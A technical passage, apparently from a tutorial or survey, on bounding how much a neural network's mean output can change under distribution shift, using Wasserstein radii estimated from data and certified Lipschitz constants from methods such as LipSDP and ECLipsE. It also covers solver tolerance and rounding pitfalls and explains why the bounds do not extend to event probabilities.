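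Without a hard limit, an engineer can estimate the mean distance from records that pair a simulated input with a real one. Biswas and Mackey (2021), in *Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings*, prove that the average distance over independent pairs converges to an upper bound on W1. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) notes that, for W1, the average is an unbiased estimate of this bound for any number of pairs.

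The average still has sampling error, but only that of an ordinary mean. If no distance exceeds D, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean distance is at most

observed average + D × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 pairs, the capped metric above (D = 0.707) and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.009. An observed average of 0.035 would justify a radius of 0.044 with 95% confidence, regardless of the input dimension.

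The mean distance between paired inputs depends heavily on how we form the pairs. Suppose the shift is a change in the program, such as widening each standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.135. If we run both versions with the same random seeds, the mean distance is 0.044, which happens to equal W1. If we run them independently, it is 0.21.

Biswas and Mackey use shared random numbers in this way to compare sampling algorithms. In a test with two 100-dimensional normal distributions, this gave a tighter bound than independent pairs or the distance between two sets of 1,000 independent samples. In another test, on distributions with two peaks, a different coupling did better. Any coupling gives a valid bound, so we can try several and keep the smallest, as long as the confidence level accounts for the number we tried.

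The two halves of the paired records must also follow P and Q. If a team records real drives and re-creates each one in the simulator, the re-created scenes follow the conditions of the real drives, which may differ from those the program would have generated. The average then bounds only the distance between Q and the re-created scenes, so we have to add the distance between those scenes and P.

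### Samples without pairs

Engineers often have a set of simulated inputs and a set of real ones with no pairing between them. We can compute W1 between the two sets by treating each as a distribution that puts equal mass on every sample. On average, this distance is at least W1(P, Q), where P and Q are the distributions the two sets were drawn from. For any function g with Lipschitz constant 1, the difference between its two sample averages has mean E_P g − E_Q g. The distance between the sets is the largest such difference over all these g, and the mean of a maximum is at least the maximum of the means, which here is W1(P, Q).

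This lets us certify a radius from unpaired samples. If no two inputs are more than D apart and each set has n samples, replacing one sample changes the computed distance by at most D/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that W1 is at most the computed distance plus D × √(ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million samples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.0017D.

In high dimensions, the distance computed from samples is large even when P and Q are identical, because the samples are far apart. Having a sample within distance r of every point in a d-dimensional cube of side 1 takes roughly 1/r^d samples, so with n samples, r is about n^(−1/d). *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that this is the exact W1 rate for d-dimensional distributions when d is at least 3.

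With a million samples, n^(−1/d) is 0.01 for d = 3 and 0.98 for d = 784. Halving it takes 2^d times as many samples, or about 10^236 times as many for d = 784. Fournier (2022) worked out explicit constants in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*. The table applies them to a million samples from a distribution on the unit cube, using the maximum norm.

| Dimension d | n^(−1/d) | Limit on the mean W1 from samples to true distribution |
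|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.037 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.72 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

No two points of this cube are more than 1 apart, so the last two limits are vacuous. Fournier also cites results in which the rate depends on the true dimension of the data, which is lower if, for example, all the images lie on a surface with few dimensions. Camera images may well lie on such a surface, but a certificate would need a proof that they do.

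Computing the distance exactly is also slow, since the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of samples. Faster approximations add their own error, so they give a certificate only if that error has a proven bound.

### Sampling error for one fixed network

Sampling raises a separate question when we know P only through samples and want the mean score under P. Much of distributionally robust optimization answers it with a Wasserstein ball around the samples. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved inequalities for the distance between samples and their source. For distributions with light tails and large enough n, these give a radius of

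(ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2)),

which covers the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the tails.

For one fixed network this is far more than we need. The ball protects the mean of every Lipschitz function at once, whereas the question concerns a single function with values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives its mean under P to within 0.0014, with 95% confidence, from a million samples in any dimension. The certificate is then

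mean score under Q ≤ sample average + 0.0014 + Lε,

where ε covers only the shift. The samples must be separate from those used to train or select the network, or the average will tend to be too optimistic.

Some methods use a single radius for both sampling error and distribution shift. In *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026), the prescribed radius protects against sampling error and moderate shift whenever the test distribution lies in the ball. For a fixed network, it's better to treat the two separately, because more data reduces the sampling error but not the shift.

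The problem is harder when the network is trained on the same samples, because the guarantee must then hold for every network that training might have produced. The classical approach makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, which requires a radius of order n^(−1/max(d, 2)). *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that, under suitable conditions, a radius of order 1/√n is enough, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the true mean of every loss in the family is then at most its worst-case mean over the ball plus a remainder of order 1/n.

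For a million samples, 1/√n is 0.001 in any dimension, although the constants also depend on the family of losses. The ball only has to give valid bounds on the means of those losses, so it no longer has to contain the true distribution. The theorem assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment, so the radius still needs a separate term for any shift.

### Calibrating a radius on earlier deployments

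A company that has deployed a system at several sites can set the radius from the shifts it measured there. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a guaranteed range for the next one. In its simplest form, we measure the distance at each of T earlier sites, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and use the one in position (T + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, as the radius. If the old and new sites are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely, this radius covers the new distance with probability at least 1 − β.

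A 95% confidence level requires at least 19 sites. With exactly 19, the radius is the largest distance among them. With 18, the formula still calls for the 19th-smallest distance, which doesn't exist, so the radius is infinite. Guo's full method first predicts a radius from features of each site and then corrects the prediction by the same rule.

The measured distances must be exact or too high. If each has a chance γ of being too low, the guarantee weakens to 1 − β − γ. This requirement is a constraint in high dimensions. When Guo checked a fast approximation against exact distances in ten cases, the average error was 25%.

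Exchangeability is the harder assumption to justify, because a new site may differ from all the earlier ones. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the calibrated radius covered the distance in 95.5% of 25,000 test tasks (the target was 95%), but coverage within individual groups of tasks ranged from 84% to 98%. In another experiment, Guo centred the ball on a learned model's prediction and measured distances with the fast approximation. Coverage was 94.7% under familiar conditions but fell to 19.4% when he deliberately made the model wrong. A calibrated radius is therefore reasonable when the next site resembles earlier ones, but it is weak evidence about a new kind of site.

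### Why a trained critic can't certify a radius

Engineers sometimes estimate W1 by training a second network, called a critic. They constrain it to have Lipschitz constant 1 and train it to maximize the gap between its mean outputs on the two distributions. But the gap for any such critic is only a lower bound on W1, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

deel-lip's *Demo 1*, from a software library for Lipschitz networks, trains a critic on synthetic images whose true distance is 35. The estimate averages 22.98 over the first round of training and 34.99 over the second, and it stays just below 35 after that. Here we know when to stop because we know the answer.

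When the true distance is unknown, so is the amount by which a critic underestimates it. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, trained six kinds of critic to measure the distance between real photographs and the output of an image generator. Their average estimates for the same two distributions ranged from 7.06 to 9.91. Apart from sampling error, the true distance is at least 9.91, so an engineer who had trained only the weakest critic would have set the radius at least 29% too low.

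A critic can still be used to show that a radius is too small. If its gap on fresh samples is clearly above 0.05, then Q is outside the ball of radius 0.05. This works only if the critic's Lipschitz constant is certified, and Li and colleagues note that the popular method of penalising large gradients during training does not guarantee a bound on that constant.

### Measuring the shift in the program's variables

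The most practical way to avoid the curse of dimensionality is to measure the shift before the program turns its variables into an image. A program might generate a scene from three numbers, such as the sun's height, the fog density and the distance to the next car. With a million samples each of simulated and real conditions, the sampling error in these three dimensions is a few hundredths of the variables' range. Comparing the images directly would involve hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

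Let g be the renderer or sensor model that turns these variables z into the network's input, and let L_g be its Lipschitz constant. Suppose the distribution of z in the program is within η of its distribution in reality. Suppose also that for the same z the real input differs from the rendered one by r on average. Then the triangle inequality gives

W1(P, Q) ≤ L_g × η + r.

The first term covers the difference between P and scenes rendered under real conditions, and the second covers the difference between those scenes and reality. Re-created drives are the right evidence for r because each pair has the same z by design.

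The example's P fits this pattern if the program sets a brightness of 0.2 and each sensor adds its own normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. Changing the brightness changes both readings equally, so L_g = √2. If the real brightness differs from 0.2 by 0.02 on average, and real and simulated readings at the same brightness differ by another 0.02, the radius is √2 × 0.02 + 0.02 ≈ 0.048.

This approach assumes that the renderer g has a finite, certified Lipschitz constant, which is difficult to establish if a small change in z can make an object suddenly appear from behind another. An engineer can avoid certifying g separately by certifying the combined function from z to the network's output. The approach also assumes that r captures everything missing from z. If the team recorded all its drives with a clean lens, neither η nor the measured r will account for dirt, and the radius will be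 too small. When a program runs for many steps, the radius may also grow from step to step.

### When no method justifies a radius

Recent work often takes the radius as given. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026), for example, bounds how often a system's trajectory leaves a predicted region under any distribution in a W1 ball, but the radius is an input to its theorem.

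An alternative is to treat the radius as a sensitivity parameter. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) does this for studies that supplement their own data with outside data. For a continuous outcome, the worst-case shift in the mean equals the radius, so a reader can interpret the radius as a bias in the outcome's units.

Suppose the mean hazard score must stay below 0.5. The mean under P is 0.400 and L is √2, so the requirement holds for every radius below 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071. Calibration drift of at most 0.03 would be well within this limit. Adding a fault that moves 1% of inputs by 5 units would raise the radius to 0.08 under the Euclidean metric, which exceeds the limit, but only to 0.037 under the capped metric, which does not.

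## Certifying the network's Lipschitz constant

Replacing the exact constant, √2, with an overestimate of 2.83 lowers the limit on the radius from 0.071 to 0.035. An underestimate is worse, because the bound may then be false. Among the methods for certifying a constant, those that give tighter values take more computing time.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

A feedforward network alternates linear maps with activation functions. Each part stretches distances by at most a factor of its Lipschitz constant, so the product of these constants is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. A linear map with weight matrix W stretches Euclidean distances by at most its operator norm ‖W‖, and ReLU never increases a distance. The product of the weight matrices' operator norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for a ReLU network.

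In the example network, both hidden neurons receive x1 + x2, so the first weight matrix, W1, has two rows equal to (1, 1). The second weight matrix, W2, is the single row (1, −1). Their norms are 2 and √2. The product is about 2.83, which is twice the true constant.

The factor of two arises because the product combines the worst case for each layer, and these two worst cases don't occur together. W1 stretches most along the direction (1, 1), and a move in that direction changes the two neurons' inputs equally. W2 gives zero for equal changes and responds most strongly to opposite ones.

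Luo and colleagues list similar rules for other ways of combining functions. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a residual block, which adds its input x to some g(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g. They also correct two constants that earlier papers had taken to be 1. Softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, has constant ½, and the sigmoid has constant ¼.

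The mismatch compounds with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) compares many methods on random ReLU networks. For a network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, the product was 106,596, while the tightest global method gave a certified bound of 7.95.

Some of the looseness depends only on how the weights are scaled. Because relu(cz) = c × relu(z) for any positive c, we can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10 without changing the function. Doing this to the second hidden neuron in the example raises the product from 2.83 to 14.3.

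Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, do the reverse and search for the scaling with the smallest product. On a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, the search lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method described below, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. The example network's original scaling already gives the smallest product, so the search cannot lower its bound.

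Even 17.88 is large for this purpose. Converting the MNIST network's outputs to probabilities with a softmax reduces the constant to 8.94, but the bound on a mean probability is still vacuous once the radius exceeds 0.112. Adding 0.004, about one grey level out of 256, to each of the 784 pixels moves an image that far in Euclidean distance.

### Trying every activation pattern

A ReLU network is linear on any region where the same neurons are on. Its exact Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length over all the on/off patterns that some input can produce. The example network has two hidden neurons, so there are four patterns to check. The second neuron can't be on alone, because x1 + x2 would have to be both above 1 and below 0. The other three patterns give the gradients already found, (1, 1) and zero, so L = √2.

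A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2^n activation patterns, so three hidden layers of 128 neurons can give more than 10^115. Probably no efficient algorithm computes the constant for every network, because the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. We can show this using max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves max-cut for every graph.

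Any connected graph can be turned into a network by giving each edge a direction and using one input per edge and one hidden ReLU neuron per vertex. Each neuron adds the inputs for edges leaving its vertex and subtracts the inputs for edges entering it. The network's output is the sum over all neurons. For a given on/off pattern, the gradient's entry for an edge is 1 or −1 if exactly one of the neurons at its two ends is on, and 0 otherwise. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between vertices whose neurons are on and vertices whose neurons are off.

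Every division into two non-empty groups occurs for some input, because the neurons' inputs can take any values that add up to zero. So L² equals the size of the largest cut, and an efficient algorithm for computing L would also solve max-cut efficiently. For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, so the network's constant is √2.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy. Kuang and colleagues list exact algorithms based on mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound, which can rule out many patterns at once but still take exponential time in general. SeqLip, a method from 2018, approximates the constant by searching the patterns of one layer at a time. In Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison, it took under 3 seconds on networks with 10 neurons per layer (1,024 patterns per layer), but did not finish within the ten-minute limit on networks with 20.

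### LipSDP

The norm product assumes only that the activation function doesn't increase distances. ReLU satisfies a stronger condition, that its slope always lies between 0 and 1. When its input rises, its output therefore rises by at most the same amount and never falls. LipSDP, introduced in 2019, uses this condition to analyze the layers jointly.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W2 φ(W1x + b1) + b2. Let Δx be the difference between two inputs and Δz the resulting change in the hidden neurons' outputs. The slope condition for neuron i is

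Δz_i × ((W1Δx)_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

We want to prove that |W2Δz|² ≤ L²|Δx|². Choose a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each neuron and suppose that, for every Δx and Δz,

|W2Δz|² − L²|Δx|² + 2 Σ λ_i Δz_i ((W1Δx)_i − Δz_i) ≤ 0.

The sum is never negative for changes the network can produce, so the first two terms together can't be positive, which is the claim.

The left-hand side is quadratic in Δx and Δz, so we can write it with a matrix. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and I the identity matrix. The blocks are:

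| | Δx | Δz |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | −L²I | W1ᵀΛ |
| Δz | ΛW1 | W2ᵀW2 − 2Λ |

L is a valid constant if this matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The block −L²I represents the change in output that L allows, and W2ᵀW2 represents the actual change. The two off-diagonal blocks relate the change in each neuron to the change in its input. The term −2Λ makes the expression negative when neurons change by more than the changes in their inputs allow. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) gives an equivalent form with a third block row.

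For a fixed network, the matrix is linear in L² and Λ, so finding the smallest L² is a semidefinite program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix, and standard solvers can handle it.

For the example, Λ = I and L² = 2 work, and we can check this without a solver. Let t be the change in x1 + x2, and let a and b be the changes in the two neurons' outputs. Then

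(a − b)² + 2a(t − a) + 2b(t − b) = t² − (t − a − b)².

The second and third terms on the left are never negative, so the squared change in the score, (a − b)², is at most t². Since t² is at most 2|Δx|², the Lipschitz constant is at most √2, which is its exact value.

LipSDP isn't exact in general. Its matrix contains the weights but no biases, so the certificate has to hold for every set of biases. If we change the second neuron's bias from −1 to 0, the example's two neurons cancel everywhere, so the score is always 0 and the true constant is 0, but LipSDP still gives √2. Kuang and colleagues construct one-hidden-layer networks in which changing only the biases raises the true constant from 0 to an amount proportional to the number of neurons.

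Λ must also be diagonal. The original paper offered a more accurate variant that coupled pairs of neurons, but a later counterexample showed that it was invalid. The variant required the difference between two neurons' changes to obey the slope limits too. Suppose one ReLU neuron is on and its input rises by 1, while another is off and its input rises by 2 without switching it on. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays the same. The first input minus the second therefore falls by 1, while the first output minus the second rises by 1, which the condition forbids. For this reason, ul Abdeen and colleagues keep Λ diagonal.

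Another limitation is that one constant describes only the steepest direction. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in control, where replacing a network with a single global constant discards how it interacts with the system around it. For the bound on a mean, we can recover some of the lost detail by certifying a separate constant for each input coordinate. Xu and Sivaranjani show that this only requires keeping the corresponding column of the first weight matrix. These constants are needed for a ground metric that weights each coordinate by its effect on the output. In the example, each coordinate has constant 1.

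### Solving one layer at a time

For a deeper network, the LipSDP matrix gains a block row for each layer, and the solver has to find all the multipliers together. In the comparison on random networks with 60 neurons per layer, the time rose from 3.8 seconds for 5 layers to 417 seconds for 25. This roughly 110-fold increase for five times the depth is closer to cubic growth than to the exponential growth Xu and Sivaranjani describe, but it is still too steep for large networks.

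Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split the large matrix condition into a chain of small ones. Start with M_0 = I and compute, for each hidden layer i,

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i.

If every M_i is positive definite, the network with output layer W_l has a Lipschitz constant L, where L² is the largest eigenvalue of W_l M_{l−1}⁻¹ W_lᵀ.

For any two inputs that differ by Δx, the matrix M_i bounds the change Δz in layer i's outputs by Δzᵀ M_i Δz ≤ |Δx|². This inequality describes an ellipsoid that contains every change the layer can produce when the input moves by one unit. The norm product uses only the length of the ellipsoid's longest radius, while the chain passes the whole shape to the next layer. ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that if each layer has to satisfy an independent condition, the best bound for each layer is its norm, so the chain's improvement over the norm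 product comes entirely from passing information between layers.

For any given set of multipliers, the chain is equivalent to the large matrix condition. ECLipsE is looser than LipSDP because it fixes each Λ_i in turn, looking only one layer ahead, and never revises it. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier for the whole layer and computes it from a formula:

λ_i = 2 / (largest eigenvalue of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ).

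For the example, the formula gives λ = 2/4 = 0.5. The matrix M_1 then has eigenvalue 0.5 along (1, −1), the direction W2 responds to, so L² = 2/0.5 = 4 and L = 2. ECLipsE itself can give a bound as close to √2 as we like. The table compares the methods on the example and on the 2025 paper's random network, which has 25 layers of 60 neurons and was run on a 12-core laptop.

| Method | Example network | 25-layer network | Time for the 25-layer network |
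|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 2.83 | 106,596 | not reported |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.00 | 270 | 0.05 s |
| ECLipsE | 1.41 | 34.2 | 44 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 1.41 | 30.6 | 186 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 1.41 | 7.95 | 417 s |

ECLipsE's bound can't be smaller than that of LipSDP solved in full, because ECLipsE searches a subset of the same multipliers, and here it is four times larger. The abstract of the 2024 paper describes ECLipsE's bounds as very close to, or even better than, the state of the art, which doesn't hold for this comparison. ECLipsE's bound can be smaller than LipSDP's when a network is so deep that an engineer has to apply LipSDP to pieces of it and multiply their constants. ECLipsE's running time grew only about sevenfold from 5 layers to 25, so it remains practical at depths where solving LipSDP in full doesn't.

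None of these constants is small. With L = 7.95, the bound on the mean of a score between 0 and 1 is vacuous for any radius above 0.126.

### Constants for a limited region

A global constant bounds the network's slope at every input, including unrealistic ones. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the 2025 successor to ECLipsE, certifies a constant that holds for pairs of inputs inside a ball around a chosen centre.

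The method works through the layers in order. The matrix from the previous layer gives a separate Lipschitz constant for each neuron's input. Multiplying this constant by the ball's radius gives an upper bound on how far the neuron's input can be from its value at the ball's centre. Within that range, the neuron's slope may have tighter bounds than 0 and 1. For example, a ReLU neuron's slope is 0 if its input stays negative and 1 if it stays positive. The method puts these tighter bounds into the matrix condition and moves on to the next layer. It takes the biases into account because it evaluates the network at the centre.

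The example uses a ball of radius 0.5 around (−0.5, −0.5). At the centre, the two neurons' inputs are −1 and −2. Each of these inputs has Lipschitz constant √2, so it can rise by at most √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.707 within the ball. Both therefore stay negative throughout the ball, and the certified local constant is 0.

A certified local constant can be far smaller than the norm product. On a 30-layer network with a norm product of 3.07 × 10^10, Xu and Sivaranjani report that the local constant approached the gradient's length at the centre, 0.0015, as the radius shrank. The bound from the most accurate version of their method dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. But local certificates aren't always smaller than global ones, because the method still chooses its multipliers one layer at a time. On a network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, the most accurate version gave 35.0 for a ball of radius 1, while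 LipSDP gave 8.3 for the whole space. Both bounds are valid in the ball, so an engineer can use the smaller one.

The paper also compares local constants with the norm product on an MNIST network that its authors trained to have small gradients. Both methods give a distance that an image can move with a guarantee that its predicted class won't change. On average, this distance was 6.14 times larger with local constants than with the norm product, which was 236. Some of that gain comes from coupling the layers and would also appear with a global LipSDP constant.

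### Using a local constant in a W1 ball

A local Lipschitz constant doesn't directly give a bound over a W1 ball, because some mass may leave the region where the constant holds. We can still get a bound if we also know how much the output can change in total.

Suppose the outputs span a range M, so that no two of them differ by more than M. Suppose also that |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L_r × d(x, x′) whenever x′ is within distance r of x. Then

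max(L_r, M/r)

is a valid slope at x for every x′. If x′ is within r, the output changes by at most L_r × d(x, x′). If x′ is further away, the change is at most M = (M/r) × r, which is less than (M/r) × d(x, x′).

For example, suppose a network has slope 10 in some region far from the data, but L_r = 1.4 for r = 1, and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. Then M/r = 1, and the pointwise slope is max(1.4, 1) = 1.4. If this holds at every input that can occur under P, the pointwise-slope bound limits the change in the mean to 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.07, compared with 0.5 from the global constant.

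The slope depends on r. With r = 0.5, M/r is 2 and the slope rises to 2. With r = 3, the neighbourhood may reach the steep region, which would raise L_r to 10. If L_r is at most 1.4, any r between 0.71 and the distance to the steep region gives a slope of 1.4 or less here.

A normal distribution puts a little probability everywhere, so no certificate for a bounded region covers all of P. Let S be the set of inputs where the slope max(L_r, M/r) holds, and let δ be the probability of falling outside S under P. We can split the coupling argument into two parts. Pairs that start in S contribute at most the slope times their distance, and pairs that start outside S contribute at most M each. The mean therefore changes by at most

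max(L_r, M/r) × ε + M × δ.

For the example's P, the probability of lying more than 0.5 from the centre (0.2, 0.2) is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. Suppose a method certifies a constant of 1.4 for pairs of inputs inside the ball of radius 1.5 around the centre. The radius-1 neighbourhood of every input within 0.5 of the centre then lies inside the certified ball. The bound is 0.07 plus 0.000004.

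The same slope holds under a ground metric capped at r, so an engineer can combine it with the smaller radius that capping gives for rare, distant faults. For a W∞ ball of radius ε, the local constant for distance ε is enough, and the M/r term is not needed.

### Networks built to have constant 1

We can build a network from layers with known Lipschitz constants instead of certifying a finished network. A square matrix W with WᵀW = I is orthogonal and preserves every Euclidean distance. A network made of such layers and activations with slopes between −1 and 1 has Lipschitz constant at most 1, because the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms is 1.

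Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform turns a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹. Björck's method starts from an arbitrary matrix and repeatedly corrects it towards the nearest orthogonal one. After a finite number of steps the result is only approximately orthogonal, so its norm may be slightly above 1. If twenty layers each have norm 1.001, the product of their norms is about 1.02, and the certificate should use that product.

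How much harm a limit on the slope does depends on what the output means. If the output is a physical quantity or a score whose value must be accurate, the limit forces errors. The hazard score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.707. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can rise by only 0.707 over that distance, so it must be wrong by at least 0.146 at one end. Under P, most inputs lie near the middle of the slope, and the best straight line with slope 1 has a root-mean-square error of about 0.041. Limiting the constant to 1 lowers the bound on the change in the mean from 0.071 to 0.050.

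If only the ranking of the class scores matters, limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself exclude any classifier a network could otherwise represent, because dividing all the scores of a network with constant L by L gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions. Any drop in accuracy then comes from training, because the usual loss functions favor large gaps between scores, and from architectures that can't represent every function with the chosen constant.

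Recent results suggest that architecture matters a great deal. Kuang and colleagues trained networks under a fixed limit on the norm product. They replaced ReLU with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input, which stretches small changes equally in every direction. For most of the limits they tested, this gave a lower classification loss than four established designs for Lipschitz-constrained networks. The norm product, the simplest bound, can therefore compete with more elaborate ones when training can adapt the network to it.

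A milder approach is to penalise steep gradients in training and certify the network afterwards. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST networks, one with such a penalty and one without. Both reached at least 98% accuracy, and the penalised network had smaller certified local constants and fewer failures under attack at every radius. But training stopped once a network reached 98%, and MNIST is an easy task, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much accuracy the penalty would sacrifice on harder problems.

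Averaging a network's output over Gaussian noise also produces a function with a known constant, whatever the original network's slope.

### Why attention needs a bounded input region

Most language models and many vision models use attention, in which each token (a vector representing a piece of the input) receives a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over products of tokens. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, but the products make attention's Lipschitz constant difficult to bound, because the slope of a product grows with the size of its factors.

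We can see this with two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, and no learned weights. The first token's scores are a × a and a × b, so its output is

p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p = sigmoid(a² − ab).

At a = 0 and b = R, p is ½, and the derivative of the output with respect to a is ½ + R²/4, which is 25.5 for R = 10 and about 2,500 for R = 100. This derivative grows without bound as R increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. If every token has size at most R, a finite constant exists, but it can grow with the square of R.

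Real models normalise their tokens before attention, which limits R, but the normalisation step can itself have a steep slope. It adds a small constant to the token's variance, so that the divisor is never zero, and divides by the square root of the sum. With the common default of 0.00001, the slope can reach 1/√0.00001 ≈ 316 for tokens whose entries are almost equal. A norm product over many such blocks soon becomes too large to be useful.

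A certificate for attention should therefore specify the region it covers. If the inputs have physical limits, as pixel values do, that region can be the whole input space. Otherwise, the local rule above extends the certificate to a W1 ball if the final output is bounded.

### Sampled gradients

Computing the gradient at many inputs and taking the largest length gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the result may be too small to use as L. Each gradient length is a lower bound because the slope between the input and a nearby point in the gradient's direction can be arbitrarily close to that length.

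Sampling can easily miss a small, steep region. If the region has probability one in a million under the sampling distribution, 100,000 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.90. A region that is rare under P can still matter, because Q may put more mass there. Gradient ascent on the gradient norm finds steeper points than random sampling, but it may stop at a local maximum.

Lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant can be used to check a certified upper bound. Luo and colleagues maximised gradients numerically to test the activation constants they had proved. If the norm of any sampled gradient exceeds the claimed constant, the certificate is wrong. If the largest sampled norm is close to the constant, a method that needs more computation can tighten the bound only slightly.

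### Solver tolerance, rounding and wrong slope limits

The L a computer returns can be invalid even when the exact L is proven valid, because solvers for semidefinite programs stop when the eigenvalue condition holds up to a small tolerance. In the example, the exact answer L² = 2 makes the largest eigenvalue zero. With Λ = I and L² = 1.99, the largest eigenvalue is 0.005. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept this and return L = 1.411, which is below the true constant of 1.414. Normal tolerances are far smaller, but they can cause the same kind of error.

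We can fix this by accepting a slightly looser bound, which leaves a margin for error. With Λ = 1.01 × I and L² = 2.03, every eigenvalue is at most −0.005, so the bound still holds if the errors are much smaller than 0.005. The constant rises by 0.7%, to 1.425. For a strict proof, we can treat the stored weights and multipliers as exact fractions and check the condition in exact arithmetic. That check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

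Xu and Sivaranjani test whether each layer's solution satisfies its matrix condition. If it doesn't, they switch to a simpler version of the method and, if necessary, to a closed formula. The test catches solver failures, but both it and the formula use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a strict certificate also needs a margin for their rounding errors.

Even the norm product can be too low, because programs often compute matrix norms by power iteration, which approaches the norm from below. Power iteration repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. For the example's W1, starting from (1, 0), the first step gives 1.41, while the true norm is 2. A safe alternative is the square root of the product of the largest absolute row sum and the largest absolute column sum, which is never below the norm. For W1, it gives √(2 × 2) = 2.

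Local methods also depend on correct slope limits for each activation. ELU's slope is γe^x for negative x, where γ is a positive parameter, so on an interval that starts at a negative number a, the lower limit must be γe^a when γ is at most 1. If γ = 1, a program that used γ as the lower limit would treat ELU as a straight line of slope 1, and therefore ELU(x) − ELU(x − 5) as constant, although the slope of this difference is about 0.95 at x = 2.

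The last source of error is rounding, which makes the deployed network compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof. If its output is always within η of the exact output, two outputs can differ by an extra 2η, and the bound for functions with small jumps gives Lε + 2η. When η is a millionth, the extra term is negligible. If compressing the weights to 8 bits changes the score by up to 0.01, the limit on the change in the mean score rises from 0.071 to 0.091.

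## Why the bound fails for event probabilities

A certified Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the mean score. It doesn't bound the change in the probability that the score is at least 0.8, even though that probability is also a mean. Let A be the set of inputs that score at least 0.8, and let 1_A be its indicator, so that Q(A) = E_Q[1_A]. The first three lines of the coupling argument still hold with 1_A in place of f, and they give

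|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ the probability that exactly one of X and Y is in A.

The fourth line would replace |1_A(Y) − 1_A(X)| with L × d(X, Y), but the indicator 1_A has no finite Lipschitz constant L. It changes by 1 across the boundary of A, so for two inputs 0.001 apart on opposite sides, L must be at least 1,000, and for two inputs a millionth apart, it must be at least a million.

### A point mass just below the threshold

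A counterexample needs only one input. Suppose P puts all its mass on an input with score 0.8 − η, for some small η > 0. Then P(A) = 0. Moving this mass by η/√2 in the direction (1, 1) raises the score to 0.8, so Q(A) = 1. All the mass moves the same distance, so W1, W2 and W∞ all equal η/√2.

Since η can be arbitrarily small, the probability of A can jump from 0 to 1 at any positive radius. A bound that uses only the radius and P(A) is therefore vacuous when P(A) = 0, even for W∞. A useful bound must account for how much of P's mass lies near A.

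The theory of weak convergence contains the same condition. Distributions converge weakly to a limit if the mean of every bounded continuous function converges to its mean under the limit. Gao and Kleywegt note that convergence in a Wasserstein distance of finite order p is equivalent to weak convergence together with convergence of the pth moments. By the portmanteau theorem, weak convergence preserves the probability of any set whose boundary has probability zero under the limit. This can fail if the boundary has positive probability. For example, point masses on inputs with scores 0.8 − 1/k can converge to a point mass on an input with score 0.8 as k grows. The probability of A is 0 under each of these point masses and 1 under the limiting distribution.

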